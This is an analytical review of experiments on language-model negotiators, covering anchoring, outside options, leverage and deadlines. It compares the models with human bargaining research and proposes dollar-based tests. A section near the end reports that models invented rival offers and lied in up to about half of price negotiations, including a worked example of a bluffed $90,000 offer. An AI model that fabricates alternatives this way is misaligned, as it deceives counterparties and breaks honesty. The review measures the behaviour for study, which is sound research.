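Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had two copies of the language model Qwen3-235B bargain over a car. A deal could cover ten terms: price, delivery time, down payment, trade-in value, model, colour, interior, warranty, service and accessories. The researchers gave each agent private weights for how much it valued each term, and drew new weights for every trial. They ran 100 trials in each of four conditions, in which neither agent, only the buyer, only the seller, or both received a ranked summary of the other side's priorities.

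In 123 negotiations over a sedan, the final price was strongly related to the first price proposed and only weakly to how much weight each agent put on price. A seller that cares more about price than about other terms should trade those terms for a higher price, so the weights ought to have mattered.

This result is suggestive, but weaker evidence than the two-factor test would provide. Cosentino and colleagues report no coefficients, so there is no slope to compare with a prediction. The agents also chose their own opening offers. An agent that wants a luxury interior and an extended warranty might open with a higher price and accept a higher one at the end, even without anchoring.

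The instructions may also have weakened the influence of the weights. Each agent's walk-away point was the worst contract within its permitted ranges, and the prompt said that any deal above that point was better than none. The prompt included a sample price of $35,000, the midpoint of the price range open to both sides. An agent that copied this figure would have reached a reasonable price without using its weights. A tester should remove sample prices from the instructions, or vary them to test whether they act as anchors too.

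Knowing the other side's priorities did little for the agent that knew them. In the results below, 0 is an agent's walk-away point and 1 is its ideal deal:

| Who received the summary | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Talks without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

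When only the seller had the summary, the buyer's score rose by 0.069, more than three standard errors. The seller showed no gain; its score fell by 0.044, which could be chance.

The agents did take in the information. Cosentino and colleagues used a language model to extract beliefs about the other side from each agent's written reasoning. By the middle of the talks, informed buyers identified the seller's priorities with an accuracy above roughly 0.7, and even uninformed agents did better than chance. The informed agents had these priorities in their prompts, so their accuracy mostly shows that they read them. But the agents failed to ask for something in return when they gave the other side what it wanted. Prices differed by less than $1,000 on average between deals where the seller gave up its preferred model or interior and deals where the buyer did.

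The researchers then required both agents to plan a trade before every offer by naming a term to concede, a term to demand in return, and a package that combined them. Among informed agents, the share of talks without a deal rose from 13 to 20 percent, which could be chance, and the deals were no more efficient. In one trial, the agents made proposals that were each sensible but brought them no closer to a deal. The buyer offered a 15 percent down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in allowance, and the seller replied by offering accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000.

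A second set of trials with DeepSeek-R1 gave similar results for the informed seller and for the trade plans. Cosentino and colleagues report no comparison of first and final prices for that model, so their anchoring result comes only from Qwen3-235B.

### Sellers told to open high

In Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, sellers received an instruction to open above their target price. Each condition consisted of 322 simulated sales, two for each of 161 items from a set of Craigslist listings, with the same model as buyer and seller. The table gives the seller's average score, where 1 is its target price and 0 is the lowest price the researchers treated as acceptable:

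| Model | No instruction | Seller told to open high | Seller told to open high, buyer warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4 | 0.37 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.76 |

The instruction to use anchoring raised prices, and warning the buyer reversed only part of the increase. But the instruction may also have made the seller bargain harder after its opening offer. In one apartment negotiation, the seller opened at $2,550 without the instruction and settled at $2,150. With the instruction, it opened at $2,750 and settled at $2,450. The opening rose by $200 and the price by $300, a slope of 1.5, because the seller also conceded $100 less after opening. One pair of negotiations is weak evidence, but a tester can avoid the problem by writing the high opening into the transcript and leaving the seller's instructions unchanged.

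Takenami and colleagues conclude that models trained to reason at length before replying are less prone to anchoring. Their results support this more clearly for one such model, QwQ, than for the other, OpenAI's o1. When the seller opened high, the buyer's score fell by 0.26 for QwQ, compared with 0.41 for Qwen2.5, the model it is based on. It fell by 0.40 for o1, about the same as GPT-4o's 0.38. Once warned, o1 lost only 0.20 and QwQ lost nothing, while GPT-4o still lost 0.32. All these models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current agents.

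The agents in the simulations also couldn't weigh an opening offer against their real values, because the researchers never gave them the lowest and highest acceptable prices. The researchers added those prices afterwards to calculate scores.

### Two opening prices for a camera

Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, changed the opening by a known amount. The seller of a camera started at $550 in one market and $520 in another, and in a third the buyer made the first offer. The table shows average final prices for three old Gemini models acting as buyers, with the slope calculated from the first two columns:

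| Buyer | Seller opens at $550 | Seller opens at $520 | Slope on the opening | Buyer opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $444.60 | $432.10 | 0.42 | $422.60 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470.20 | $455.40 | 0.49 | $434.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481.40 | $476.00 | 0.18 | $485.60 |

All three buyers paid more after the higher opening. Oh and colleagues also suggest that buyers benefit from going first, but Gemini 1.5 Flash paid more when it went first. Each average price comes from ten negotiations, and the researchers report no measure of spread, so the $5.40 difference for Flash could easily be noise. The same team had already published identical prices in *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025), so the two papers count as one experiment.

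Even the larger slopes have several possible explanations. The seller was also a language model, and it may have stayed close to its own opening while the buyer responded normally. Or the buyer may have reasonably inferred a lower cost from the lower ask. Since only the opening changed, the results don't show whether the opening outweighed the buyer's budget.

A transcript from the same paper shows why clinging to an opening offer is hard to recognise from the first and last bids alone. A GPT-4o-mini buyer with a $500 budget bid $480, then $475, then $450, and finally bought the camera for $480. The seller had meanwhile come down from $550 to $500. The buyer's first and last bids suggest that it never moved, but it had lowered its offer twice before returning to $480.

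### How people respond to a first offer

Anchoring is also common in human negotiation. *First offers as anchors* (Galinsky and Mussweiler, 2001) reports three experiments in which whichever party made the first offer, buyer or seller, got the better outcome. First offers also strongly predicted the final price. A moderate slope on the opening offer would therefore not distinguish a language model from people, though it would still be a fault in an agent that has better information.

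*Precious Property or Magnificent Money?* summarises two explanations researchers have proposed for the influence of a first number. People may start from that number and adjust too little, or it may direct their attention to facts that support it. According to HBS Working Knowledge's *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations*, a high list price led estate agents to notice a house's spacious rooms and new roof and to overlook its small yard.

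The second explanation suggests a remedy, which is for the party receiving the first offer to concentrate on information that conflicts with it. Galinsky and Mussweiler found that doing this eliminated the advantage of going first. Takenami and colleagues' simulations, by contrast, warned buyers about the seller's tactic but gave them no competing fact to consider.

A tester can try the same remedy on the seller agent by repeating the two-factor test, but requiring the agent to write down what the machine is worth to it if the talks fail before it names its final price. If the slope on that value rises from 0.05 towards 0.5, the agent could use the figure but hadn't been paying attention to it. If the slope stays at 0.05, the agent still follows the opening offer even after writing the figure down.

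In the bargaining experiment in *Startup Contracting and Entrepreneur-Investor Bargaining (Long Version)* (2026), more aggressive openings led to better terms when the parties agreed, but also made agreement less likely. Anchoring tests should therefore also include negotiations that fail.

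## Outside options and disagreement payoffs

The tests so far have raised what the machine is worth to the seller if the talks fail. A firm offer from another dealer also strengthens the seller's position, but it should affect the demand differently, so it needs its own test. In both tests, the instructions should state what the alternative is, its amount in dollars and when the seller can take it, because a BATNA figure alone doesn't establish which prediction applies.

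### Two tests in dollars

For the disagreement payoff, the seller's private instructions can read: "If the talks end without a sale, you keep the machine, which is worth $60,000 to you. Nobody else wants to buy it." The other scenario changes $60,000 to $70,000. The instructions' last sentence keeps the agent from assuming it can find another buyer. With the single-offer buyer from the earlier example, whose chance of accepting falls steadily between $70,000 and $100,000, the predicted slope is one half.

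That buyer is unsuitable for testing outside options. If the seller names one price and can still sell to the dealer after a refusal, the dealer's offer is what the seller gets without a deal, so it works as a disagreement payoff, with a slope of one half at every level. The outside option principle applies only if the seller can choose between leaving and continuing to bargain.

A scripted buyer can provide that choice. It raises its bid every round until it reaches $80,000, then stops unless the seller shows it a written offer above $80,000. In that case it bids $100 more than the offer, up to its limit of $100,000. The seller's instructions include this rule, set no last round and no penalty for waiting, and end with: "Another dealer has offered you $75,000 in writing. You can leave the talks and take it at any time." A seller with this offer should hold out for $80,000. If the offer is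 $85,000 instead, the seller should show it to the buyer and sell for $85,100.

The tester needs at least four rival offers, two on each side of $80,000. Different kinds of seller would then produce these slopes:

| Seller | Disagreement payoff, $60,000 to $70,000 | Rival offer, $65,000 to $75,000 | Rival offer, $85,000 to $95,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows theory | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Treats every alternative as a disagreement payoff | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
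| Sells at $80,000 unless that would be a loss | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always demands $95,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The seller that habitually settles for $80,000 passes the rival-offer test perfectly. Only the disagreement-payoff test reveals the habit, which is the main reason to run both. Another check uses a buyer that can pay $120,000 but stops raising its offer at $90,000. A rival offer of $85,000 should not change the outcome with this buyer, so a seller that still settles for $80,000 or $85,000 is accepting less than the buyer would have paid.

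The agent's demand should stay the same when the rival offer rises from $65,000 to $75,000, so passing an equivalence test between those two scenarios counts in the agent's favour. An equivalence bound of $2,500 is half the increase expected over that range if the rival offer were a disagreement payoff, and a quarter of the increase predicted between $85,000 and $95,000. If prices have a standard deviation of $4,000, 44 runs per scenario are enough for either comparison.

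Many language models avoid selling at a loss. In the business-school exercises of Zhu and colleagues, the 13 models kept to their BATNAs in 95 to 100 percent of cases. Liang and Xu found that the weakest models in their supply-contract negotiations accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of cases, compared with 0.6 percent for mid-level models and none for the strongest. These figures show that an agent has a floor, but the seller with the $80,000 habit also has one, so a floor doesn't establish that an agent's demands take its bargaining situation into account.

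### People and models selling a house

The best-known claim that language models ignore their bargaining position comes from a study of house negotiations that Shah and colleagues published in December 2025. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer could pay up to $235,000. Both knew the $240,000 asking price and the recent prices of similar houses. Each of four OpenAI models played 100 negotiations against itself, some in free text and some with numbers only. The human results came from an earlier experiment with the same house.

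Each cell below gives the free-text result first and the numbers-only result second. The rigidity index is the one fitted to the offer curves. A high value means an agent bunched its movement into a few rounds.

| Negotiator | Median price, $ thousands | Buyer's rigidity index | Seller's rigidity index |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 230.0 / 230.0 | 0.64 / 0.60 | 0.72 / 0.65 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 225.0 / 225.0 | 0.008 / 0.04 | 0.58 / 0.60 |
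| GPT-4.1-nano | 228.5 / 228.0 | 0.39 / 0.33 | 0.61 / 0.57 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 225.0 / 225.0 | 0.22 / 0.19 | 0.74 / 0.71 |
| o4-mini | 226.3 / 226.0 | 0.11 / 0.12 | 0.56 / 0.53 |

People settled at the midpoint, while two of the models typically sold at the lowest price the seller could accept. Yet people had the higher rigidity index in 14 of the 16 comparisons with a model in the same role and format. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o-mini as seller. Judged by the index alone, people are more rigid than most of these models. Evidence that the models ignore their bargaining situation therefore has to come from what happened when their bargaining position changed.

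### Six versions of leverage

Shah and colleagues rewrote the instructions to make one or both sides strong or weak. They ran each version with and without "context", meaning the description of the house and the prices of its neighbours. The median prices, in thousands of dollars, were:

| Model | Context | Strong seller | Weak seller | Strong buyer | Weak buyer | Both weak | Both strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
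| GPT-4.1-mini | Yes | 232.5 | 232.5 | 230 | 233.8 | 233.8 | 230 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | No | 225 | 225 | 225 | 225 | 225 | 225 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | Yes | 235 | 235 | 235 | 235 | 235 | 233.8 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | No | 232.5 | 232.5 | 231 | 235 | 231 | 235 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Yes | 225 | 225 | 225 | 225 | 225 | 225 |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 225 | 225 | 227.5 | 225 | 225 | 225 |
| o4-mini | Yes | 226.3 | 235 | 235 | 233.8 | 225 | 225 |
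| o4-mini | No | 225 | 225 | 225 | 225 | 225 | 225 |

With context, GPT-4o-mini's median was $225,000 in all six scenarios and GPT-4.1-nano's was $235,000 in five. The paper's discussion gives these counts as three and four, which doesn't match its table. The two models' prices look equally fixed, GPT-4o-mini's at the buyer's best price and GPT-4.1-nano's at the seller's.

The first four scenarios form two pairs, and only one side's position differs within each pair. The price should be higher with a strong seller than with a weak one, and higher with a weak buyer than with a strong one. Testing four models with and without context gives 16 comparisons. The median price stayed the same in 11, moved in the expected direction in two, and moved in the opposite direction in three. The largest change was in the wrong direction. With context, o4-mini's price was $8,700 lower when the seller was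 strong than when the seller was weak.

In nine of the 11 unchanged comparisons, the median was at one side's limit, which can hide a change in the demand. A seller that wanted $245,000 when strong and $238,000 when weak may end up at $235,000 both times, because the buyer can't pay more. Opening offers avoid this problem. According to Shah and colleagues, weak sellers still opened very high and strong buyers very low, except that GPT-4o-mini opened somewhat lower as a weak seller when it had no context.

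GPT-4.1-nano was the only model whose rigidity index followed its bargaining position when it had context, meaning facts about the house. With context, the index was 0.71 when the model was strong and 0.54 when it was weak. Without context, the pattern reversed, with 0.24 when strong and 0.74 when weak, even though removing the facts about the house did not change the model's leverage. The model may have bargained differently without those facts, but the index depends on a curve fitted to a handful of offers, and Shah and colleagues report no test of either difference.

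The speed of concessions was no more orderly. When the scenarios included context, o4-mini conceded fastest as a buyer in the stronger position. In a numbers-only version, it hardly conceded as a weak seller and conceded moderately otherwise. Both patterns are the opposite of what a good bargainer would do.

### Leverage without an amount

These results show that the models' prices followed no sensible pattern, but they don't show that the models ignored their outside options. Shah and colleagues changed leverage and time pressure together. The strong seller had plenty of interest from buyers and was in no hurry, while the weak buyer had no other house in view and had a family that wanted one soon. A model that responded only to time pressure would produce the same prices as one that responded only to its outside options.

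The instructions also described leverage in words. The strong seller had "a serious prospective buyer", and the strong buyer had several other houses, "a couple of them around the same price". Neither could tell what its alternative was worth. Both sides' limits stayed at $225,000 and $235,000 in every scenario. If those limits already reflect what each side gets without a deal, Nash's solution puts the price at $230,000 in all six scenarios, so the predicted slope is zero. Only the difference in time pressure clearly justifies a different price, and because no one stated the cost of waiting, theory predicts the direction of that change but not its size.

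Some of the prices in the instructions worked against the effect of leverage. The weak seller wanted to sell "come what may" in a recession, but its instructions also set a minimum of $225,000 and a preferred price of $240,000, so a seller that opened high was following part of its instructions. The strong and weak buyers both had a target price of $225,000, which was also the seller's minimum. Buyers that kept bidding $225,000 may have been aiming at the target they were given, so their opening bids are weak evidence of whether they could judge their own strength.

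Since each model played itself, the final price also combines the seller's response with the buyer's. If a strong seller asks for more and the same model, as buyer, becomes more stubborn in reply, the price may not move. People played only the original version, not the six scenarios, so the paper has no human evidence about leverage to support its contrast between inflexible models and people who "smoothly adapt."

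Shah and colleagues conclude that negotiating ability does not improve with better models, which is a lot to infer from four small models, all released by OpenAI in 2024 and 2025.

### Stronger models with stated payoffs

More recent evidence points the other way, though it comes from a different game. In *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol with every amount stated. A seller could spend $8,000 to adapt a product for one buyer, raising its value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. Nobody else would pay anything for it. Once the seller had spent the money, a buyer free to set the price could offer almost nothing, so adapting made sense only if a contract protected the seller.

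The models followed that logic exactly. When the buyer could either pay a fixed $15,000 or go without, the seller adapted the product in all 288 games. When the buyer could refuse the fixed price and then make its own offer, the seller never adapted. The results were the same after the researchers removed the instruction to maximize profit. When they drew new numbers under which the buyer would pay the fixed price even for an unadapted product, adapting was wasteful, and none of the 48 sellers did it.

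In a further experiment, Yao and colleagues changed bargaining power directly. The agent was a buyer that chose how much to invest, and either the agent or a pricing program set the price. Both models invested only when they set the price, and they chose the most profitable level in all 768 decisions. A smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, gave up an average of $88,900 out of a possible $137,000 when it set the price, mostly by offering the program far more than necessary. Explaining how the program would respond cut that loss to $37,200, and cut Claude Haiku 5.5's loss from $31,800 to $5,100. So the smaller models' losses came at least partly from difficulty working out what their position allowed.

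The results from the house negotiations may therefore not hold for the strongest models. But the newer games used single take-it-or-leave-it offers, with no haggling, and the seller's alternative was always worth nothing. So we still don't know whether these models would raise their demands when a rival offer rises from $85,000 to $95,000.

### How far people respond

The 1989 experiment by Binmore and colleagues is the most favourable human evidence for the outside option principle. For a seller with a rival offer of $70,000, its results support a price of $80,000 rather than $85,000. Ignoring a low rival offer would therefore also be acceptable for an agent judged by a human standard.

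Kahn and Murnighan's results were more mixed. Players who had an outside option seemed to expect the excessive demands of those without one. Depending on the measure, behaviour changed by 48 to 88 percent of the predicted amount.

How much people respond to disagreement payoffs depends on the bargaining format. In Anbarci and Feltovich's 2013 experiment, people responded about half as much as predicted. The slope on a subject's own disagreement payoff was about 0.2 when both sides made a single simultaneous demand and about 0.3 when they could exchange proposals freely. A human seller whose fallback improves by $10,000 might therefore add $2,000 or $3,000 to the price, while Nash's solution adds $5,000.

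A later experiment, reported in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017), helps to explain the shortfall. Its 176 subjects earned their disagreement payoffs by converting letters into numbers, at 15 pence a word, before they bargained over £10. In about a quarter of the pairs, one person had earned more than £5, so an equal split would have paid that person less than disagreement.

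The table below adds the slope on a bargainer's own payoff to the slope on the opponent's, ignoring signs. In theory the total is 1, even if one side is the stronger bargainer. The same rule makes the slopes on the two ends of the machine's bargaining range add up to 1.

| Format | Equal split better than both fallbacks | Equal split worse than one side's fallback |
|---|---|---|
| One simultaneous demand each | 0.27 | 0.70 |
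| Free exchange of proposals | 0.67 | 0.82 |

Only the 0.82 was statistically compatible with full use of bargaining power. When an equal split was safe for both sides, it made up 54 percent of agreements in the simultaneous format and 42 percent in the free format. When it would have meant a loss, those shares fell to 5 and 8 percent. People seem to keep to an equal split until it would lose them money, much as the seller that habitually asks for $80,000 keeps to its price. To look for the same tendency in an agent, a tester can add a third disagreement payoff of $85,000. An agent that demands $80,000 at both lower payoffs and raises its price only at $85,000 is guarding against a loss but otherwise ignoring its bargaining position.

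### Theory or people as the standard

Experts don't agree on which theory describes human bargaining best. Navarro and Veszteg (2020) note that some experimenters find their results essentially in line with game theory, while others think concern for the other side's payoff explains the data better. Navarro and Veszteg still call bargaining a black box, despite more than fifty years of research on it.

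Liang and Xu argue that an agent working for a firm should be judged by whether it advances the firm's interests, not by whether it bargains like a person. That favours theory as the standard, and it is a good reason not to excuse a seller that adds $2,500 when it could have added $5,000. But the most profitable demand depends on the buyer. If human buyers insist on equal splits, a seller that holds out for the theoretical price may lose sales. A tester whose agent will face people should build the scripted buyer from human data and work out the best response to that script.

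In the contract games of Yao and colleagues, the models played perfectly by the standard of theory but failed by the standard of human behavior. When the buyer could refuse the fixed price and make its own offer, the models never adapted the product, while human sellers in an earlier experiment adapted it in 67.2 percent of pairs. Each adaptation would have created $4,000 of value after its cost, so the human pairs produced more total value by departing from theory. The models were not rigid by either standard, since they went from never adapting to always adapting when the contract changed.

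The choice of standard therefore matters less for detecting rigidity than for judging skill. A tester should take the predicted slope from theory and can use human results to see how large a shortfall is ordinary. A verdict of rigidity is safest when the agent's response is well below both the prediction and the human results. In the simultaneous format with a safe equal split, the two human slopes add up to 0.27. If they were equal, the slope on a person's own payoff would be about 0.135, and a $10,000 change in that payoff would produce a response of $1,350. That is barely above the $1,250 bound in the stricter equivalence test described earlier, so people would come close to counting as rigid. To avoid this, a tester should let the two sides exchange several offers or choose a smaller bound.

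### Invented rival offers

An agent can also claim alternatives that it doesn't have. In the original house negotiations, Shah and colleagues report that o4-mini made up a BATNA 7 percent of the time, GPT-4.1-nano 5 percent and people 3 percent. The models invented alternatives more often when they had no context. These figures are weak evidence for ranking the three, because the differences are small and the labels came from another language model whose agreement with human labels averaged only 0.62. It is more informative that people did it too, because a model could have learned the tactic from human examples.

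False statements are common in bargaining over price alone. Zhu and colleagues used a language model to judge whether agents lied, including about their own BATNA. The lie rate of o4-mini rose from 6.4 percent in negotiations over several terms to 46.8 percent in a negotiation over price, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 23.3 to 50.4 percent. Zhu and colleagues suggest that price negotiations rely more on claims nobody can check, such as quotes from other firms. The rates cover every kind of lie, so they don't show how often an agent invented a rival offer.

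A seller with no alternative may invent a $90,000 offer because the price would rise if the buyer believed it. This doesn't prove the seller is rigid, since it may still respond properly to a real offer. Rigidity is more likely if the seller bluffs about its leverage and also ignores a real alternative. To check for this, the tester runs the machine sale once with no rival offer and once with a real offer of $85,000, and records what the seller claims and the lowest price it accepts each time.

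Suppose the seller mentions "another buyer at $90,000" in 40 of 100 runs without a rival offer and in 41 of 100 runs with one, and accepts $82,000 in both conditions. The claim doesn't depend on whether the seller has a rival offer, and when it does have one, it loses $3,000 by selling at $82,000. The scripted buyer should respond only to written offers that the tester has supplied. Otherwise a false claim could raise the price, and the tester might mistake a successful bluff for a response to the real offer.

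## Deadlines

A seller's alternatives determine what it gets if the talks fail, and the time left affects how likely they are to fail. As a deadline approaches, the seller should become more willing to accept a bid, even if the machine's value, the buyer's limit and any rival offers stay the same. An agent that refuses the same bid with three minutes left and with three seconds left may be rigid, or it may not know how much time is left.

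### When waiting stops paying

Suppose the buyer has bid $75,000, and the seller hopes to get $80,000 by refusing. If the talks fail, the seller keeps a machine worth $60,000 to it. With p as the chance of still reaching a deal, refusing is worth, in thousands of dollars,

80p + 60(1 − p)

This is more than 75 only if p is above 75 percent. The seller is risking $15,000 to gain $5,000, so it needs odds of better than three to one. In general, waiting pays if

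p > (current bid − value without a deal) / (hoped-for price − value without a deal)

If the machine is worth $70,000 to the seller, the required chance drops to 50 percent, because the seller loses less if the deal fails. A seller with a better fallback should therefore hold out longer.

The chance of a deal falls as time runs out because fewer exchanges fit into what remains. To put numbers on this, suppose each exchange takes 40 seconds, a refused bid lapses, and the buyer has an even chance of offering $80,000 in any later exchange. The seller should then accept any bid above these amounts:

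| Time left | Exchanges left | Chance of getting $80,000 | Lowest bid worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 seconds | 4 | 94% | $78,750 |
| 120 seconds | 3 | 88% | $77,500 |
| 80 seconds | 2 | 75% | $75,000 |
| 40 seconds | 1 | 50% | $70,000 |
| Time only to reply | 0 | 0% | $60,000 |

The seller's minimum price should fall by $8,750 as the time left drops from 160 to 40 seconds. A seller that insists on $78,000 throughout is not responding to the deadline. The minimum should also fall faster near the end, whereas a discount factor reduces the gain by the same proportion every round.

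The prediction changes if the buyer leaves the $75,000 bid open. The seller then loses nothing by waiting until its last chance to reply, so a seller that refuses until that point and then accepts is bargaining well.

### How people behave near a deadline

People often settle at the last moment. Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker (1988), in *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining*, studied pairs who could make offers in any order until a fixed time ran out, and found that agreements clustered near the end. According to Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth (2003), in *Bargaining under a deadline*, this clustering changes far less with the bargaining conditions than other features of the outcome do. They also cite a sample of civil lawsuits in which 70 percent settled in the last 30 days before trial and 13 percent on the day itself.

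A long run of refusals is therefore ordinary human behaviour, much like that of the late conceder described earlier.

Gneezy and colleagues tested whether a deadline also changes the terms people accept. A proposer offered a responder a share of 25 tokens. After each refusal, the proposer could raise the offer or end the game, which left both with nothing. Without a deadline, the responder should in theory hold out for 24 tokens, because the proposer would rather keep one token than none. With a deadline, the proposer can wait until the last second and offer a single token.

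The average accepted offer was 13.3 tokens without a deadline, 11.5 with three minutes and 10.5 with one minute. Receivers settled for less when time was shorter, but the drop was much smaller than the predicted fall from 24 to 1. Deadlines also reduced the share of games that ended in agreement, from 87 percent without a deadline to 80 percent with three minutes and 78 percent with one.

Even without a deadline, receivers faced the same kind of choice as the seller with the $75,000 bid. The other person ended the game 2.4 percent of the time when a receiver refused 12 tokens, and 19.5 percent of the time when a receiver refused 13. Holding out for one more token was therefore worth 12.69 tokens on average after an offer of 12, but only 11.27 after an offer of 13. A receiver who wanted the most money should have refused 12 and accepted 13. Thirteen was the most common accepted offer, but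 receivers turned it down in 128 of 208 cases, so people also hold out for longer than is profitable.

### Language models against a clock

A more basic question for a language model is whether it keeps track of time at all. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had two copies of the same model play a hiring manager and a job candidate negotiating seven terms, including salary, vacation and start date. Each had a private table of points for every term, and either could leave for an alternative worth 4,500 points.

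The agents had four, five or six minutes to negotiate. Each message took as long as it would take to speak at 150 words a minute, plus the time the model took to produce it. Both agents knew the rate and the total time but had no clock. They received no other information about time in one condition, while in the other a line above each incoming message gave the number of seconds left.

The main experiment used GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and ran 100 negotiations in each cell:

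| Time limit | Deals when agents knew only the total time | Deals when agents saw the time left |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 0 | 8 |
| 5 minutes | 1 | 33 |
| 6 minutes | 11 | 56 |
| All | 12 of 300 | 97 of 300 |

In the failed negotiations, the last offers were worth about 19,500 points to the two sides combined, more than double the 9,000 they could have had by walking away.

Showing agents the time left made the odds of acceptance 6.4 times as high for offers with the same value to the receiver and the same time limit. Agents still took an offer's value into account, with each extra 1,000 points doubling the odds.

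It is less clear whether the clock also changed what the agents asked for. Sehgal and colleagues report that the quality of offers hardly changed, but they measured it by adding both sides' points together. A manager could give up a good deal of salary to the candidate without changing that total, and in the machine sale no concession would change it.

The same model reached a deal in 98 to 100 percent of talks when the limit was five to nine total messages instead of a number of minutes. In each of the five failures, an agent chose its alternative to a deal. In the timed talks where the agents had no clock, they exchanged 6.7 messages on average and almost always failed to agree, but with a cap of five messages they agreed 99 percent of the time.

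The two settings aren't perfectly comparable, as Sehgal and colleagues acknowledge. Under a message limit, an agent doesn't have to estimate the time, and a long message counts the same as a short one. But the comparison does show that this model could compromise. A tester who had only the timed transcripts would have seen the agent turn down good offers until the talks collapsed, and might well have called it rigid.

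The agents could have roughly estimated the elapsed time. Their messages averaged 93 words, or about 37 seconds at the stated speaking rate, so six messages took nearly four minutes. An agent that made this estimate would have known that a four-minute negotiation was about to end.

The speaking delay did not cause the result, because without it, and with a 30-second limit, the clock still raised the share of deals from 1 to 84 percent. A second scenario, in which a start-up hires an animator, is less informative because it produced so few deals. At the three longest limits, the clock raised the deal rate from zero to between 3 and 5 percent.

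### Reminders, arithmetic and a call to hurry

The clock gave the agents information they lacked, but it also reminded them on every turn that a deadline existed. Either effect might explain why it helped, so Sehgal and colleagues tried three other prompts to separate them.

In one condition, every turn included a line urging the agents to act because the deadline was approaching, without saying how much time was left. GPT-5.1-chat-latest closed more deals with this line than with the countdown. Because the line was the same on every turn, it didn't tell the agents how much time had passed. The result therefore shows that the model could settle quickly when urged to, and that seeing the number of seconds left wasn't enough to make it do so, but not that the model could tell whether it was early or late in the negotiation.

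In May 2026 they added two tests on three models. In one, a line on every turn repeated the total time, such as 300 seconds, without saying how much was left. In the other, the agents had to count the words so far, convert them to seconds and subtract the result from the total before each move. Each figure below is the percentage of 300 negotiations that ended in a deal. The two tests ran in separate batches, each with its own comparison groups:

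| Test and model | Total time stated once | Added prompt | Time left shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated total, GPT-4.1 | 40.0 | 47.3 | 68.0 |
| Repeated total, GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 2.3 | 6.7 | 23.0 |
| Repeated total, GPT-5-mini | 19.0 | 16.3 | 28.0 |
| Time arithmetic, GPT-4.1 | 43.3 | 55.7 | 70.3 |
| Time arithmetic, GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 1.7 | 35.7 | 23.7 |
| Time arithmetic, GPT-5-mini | 16.3 | 14.3 | 35.3 |

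Repeating the total helped two models a little, but far less than the countdown did, so a forgotten deadline explains only a small part of the failures. The arithmetic helped GPT-5.1-chat-latest more than the countdown did, helped GPT-4.1 about half as much as the countdown, and didn't help GPT-5-mini.

With the speaking delay removed, GPT-5-mini closed only 21, 52 and 60 percent of deals at the three time limits when instructed to do the arithmetic, compared with 95 to 98 percent when it knew only the total time. The calculation may have used up time, since the clock runs while a model reasons, but the experiment didn't test this. A tester who adds such an instruction to help an agent should check that it doesn't hurt its performance.

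### Models that hardly closed any deals

Sehgal and colleagues tested ten models or settings. The countdown raised the deal rate in nine, but the increase was statistically significant in only five after correction for multiple comparisons. Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched off reached a deal about 31 percent of the time with or without the countdown, and the researchers could not explain why.

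Several other agents closed so few deals under either condition that we can learn little from the comparison about their sense of time. Some were too slow to send many messages. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B produced about 2,500 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning before each message and sent only two messages per negotiation. GPT-5 produced about 1,800 and sent two or three. These agents may have been willing to concede but ran out of time before they could.

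Claude Sonnet 4.5 closed no deals without the countdown and at most 3.7 percent with it. Sehgal and colleagues suggest that weak bargaining may have been the main problem. Long messages may also have contributed. With reasoning off, its messages averaged about 200 words, or 80 seconds of speaking time, which left time for about three. GPT-5.1 (not the chat version) wrote messages of similar length and did almost as badly. The paper reports message-limit results only for GPT-5.1-chat-latest, so it is unknown whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5.1 would have reached agreement if given five messages.

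Long messages can also be evidence of poor time management, because the agents knew how much time each word used. A tester should record the number and length of messages as well as the offers. An agent that runs out of time after two messages has shown hardly any concession behaviour to judge.

No people took part in the experiment, so it can't show how unusual these failures are. People without a clock might also misjudge four minutes. All the models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

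The prompts also give the value of walking away but not of running out of time. An agent might reasonably have assumed that it would get its alternative in either case. That assumption wouldn't justify refusing a much better offer, but the seller's calculation above depends on what the seller gets if time runs out, so a test should specify this.

### When delay has no price

Models can also settle too slowly when the cost of delay is explicit and no clock is involved. In Liang and Xu's supply-contract negotiations, talks could last at most ten rounds, and the prompts stated both sides' discount factors. Their benchmark equilibrium predicts agreement after 1.25 rounds on average at every level of patience in their main experiment. When each round of delay reduced both sides' gains by 10 percent, the models took 3.39 rounds. When it reduced the buyer's gain by 60 percent and the seller's by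 10 percent, they still took 2.63 rounds.

The models sped up when delay was more expensive, so they didn't ignore its cost. But in that setting they still lost 39 percent of the possible surplus, mostly through delay, compared with about 5 percent for the benchmark.

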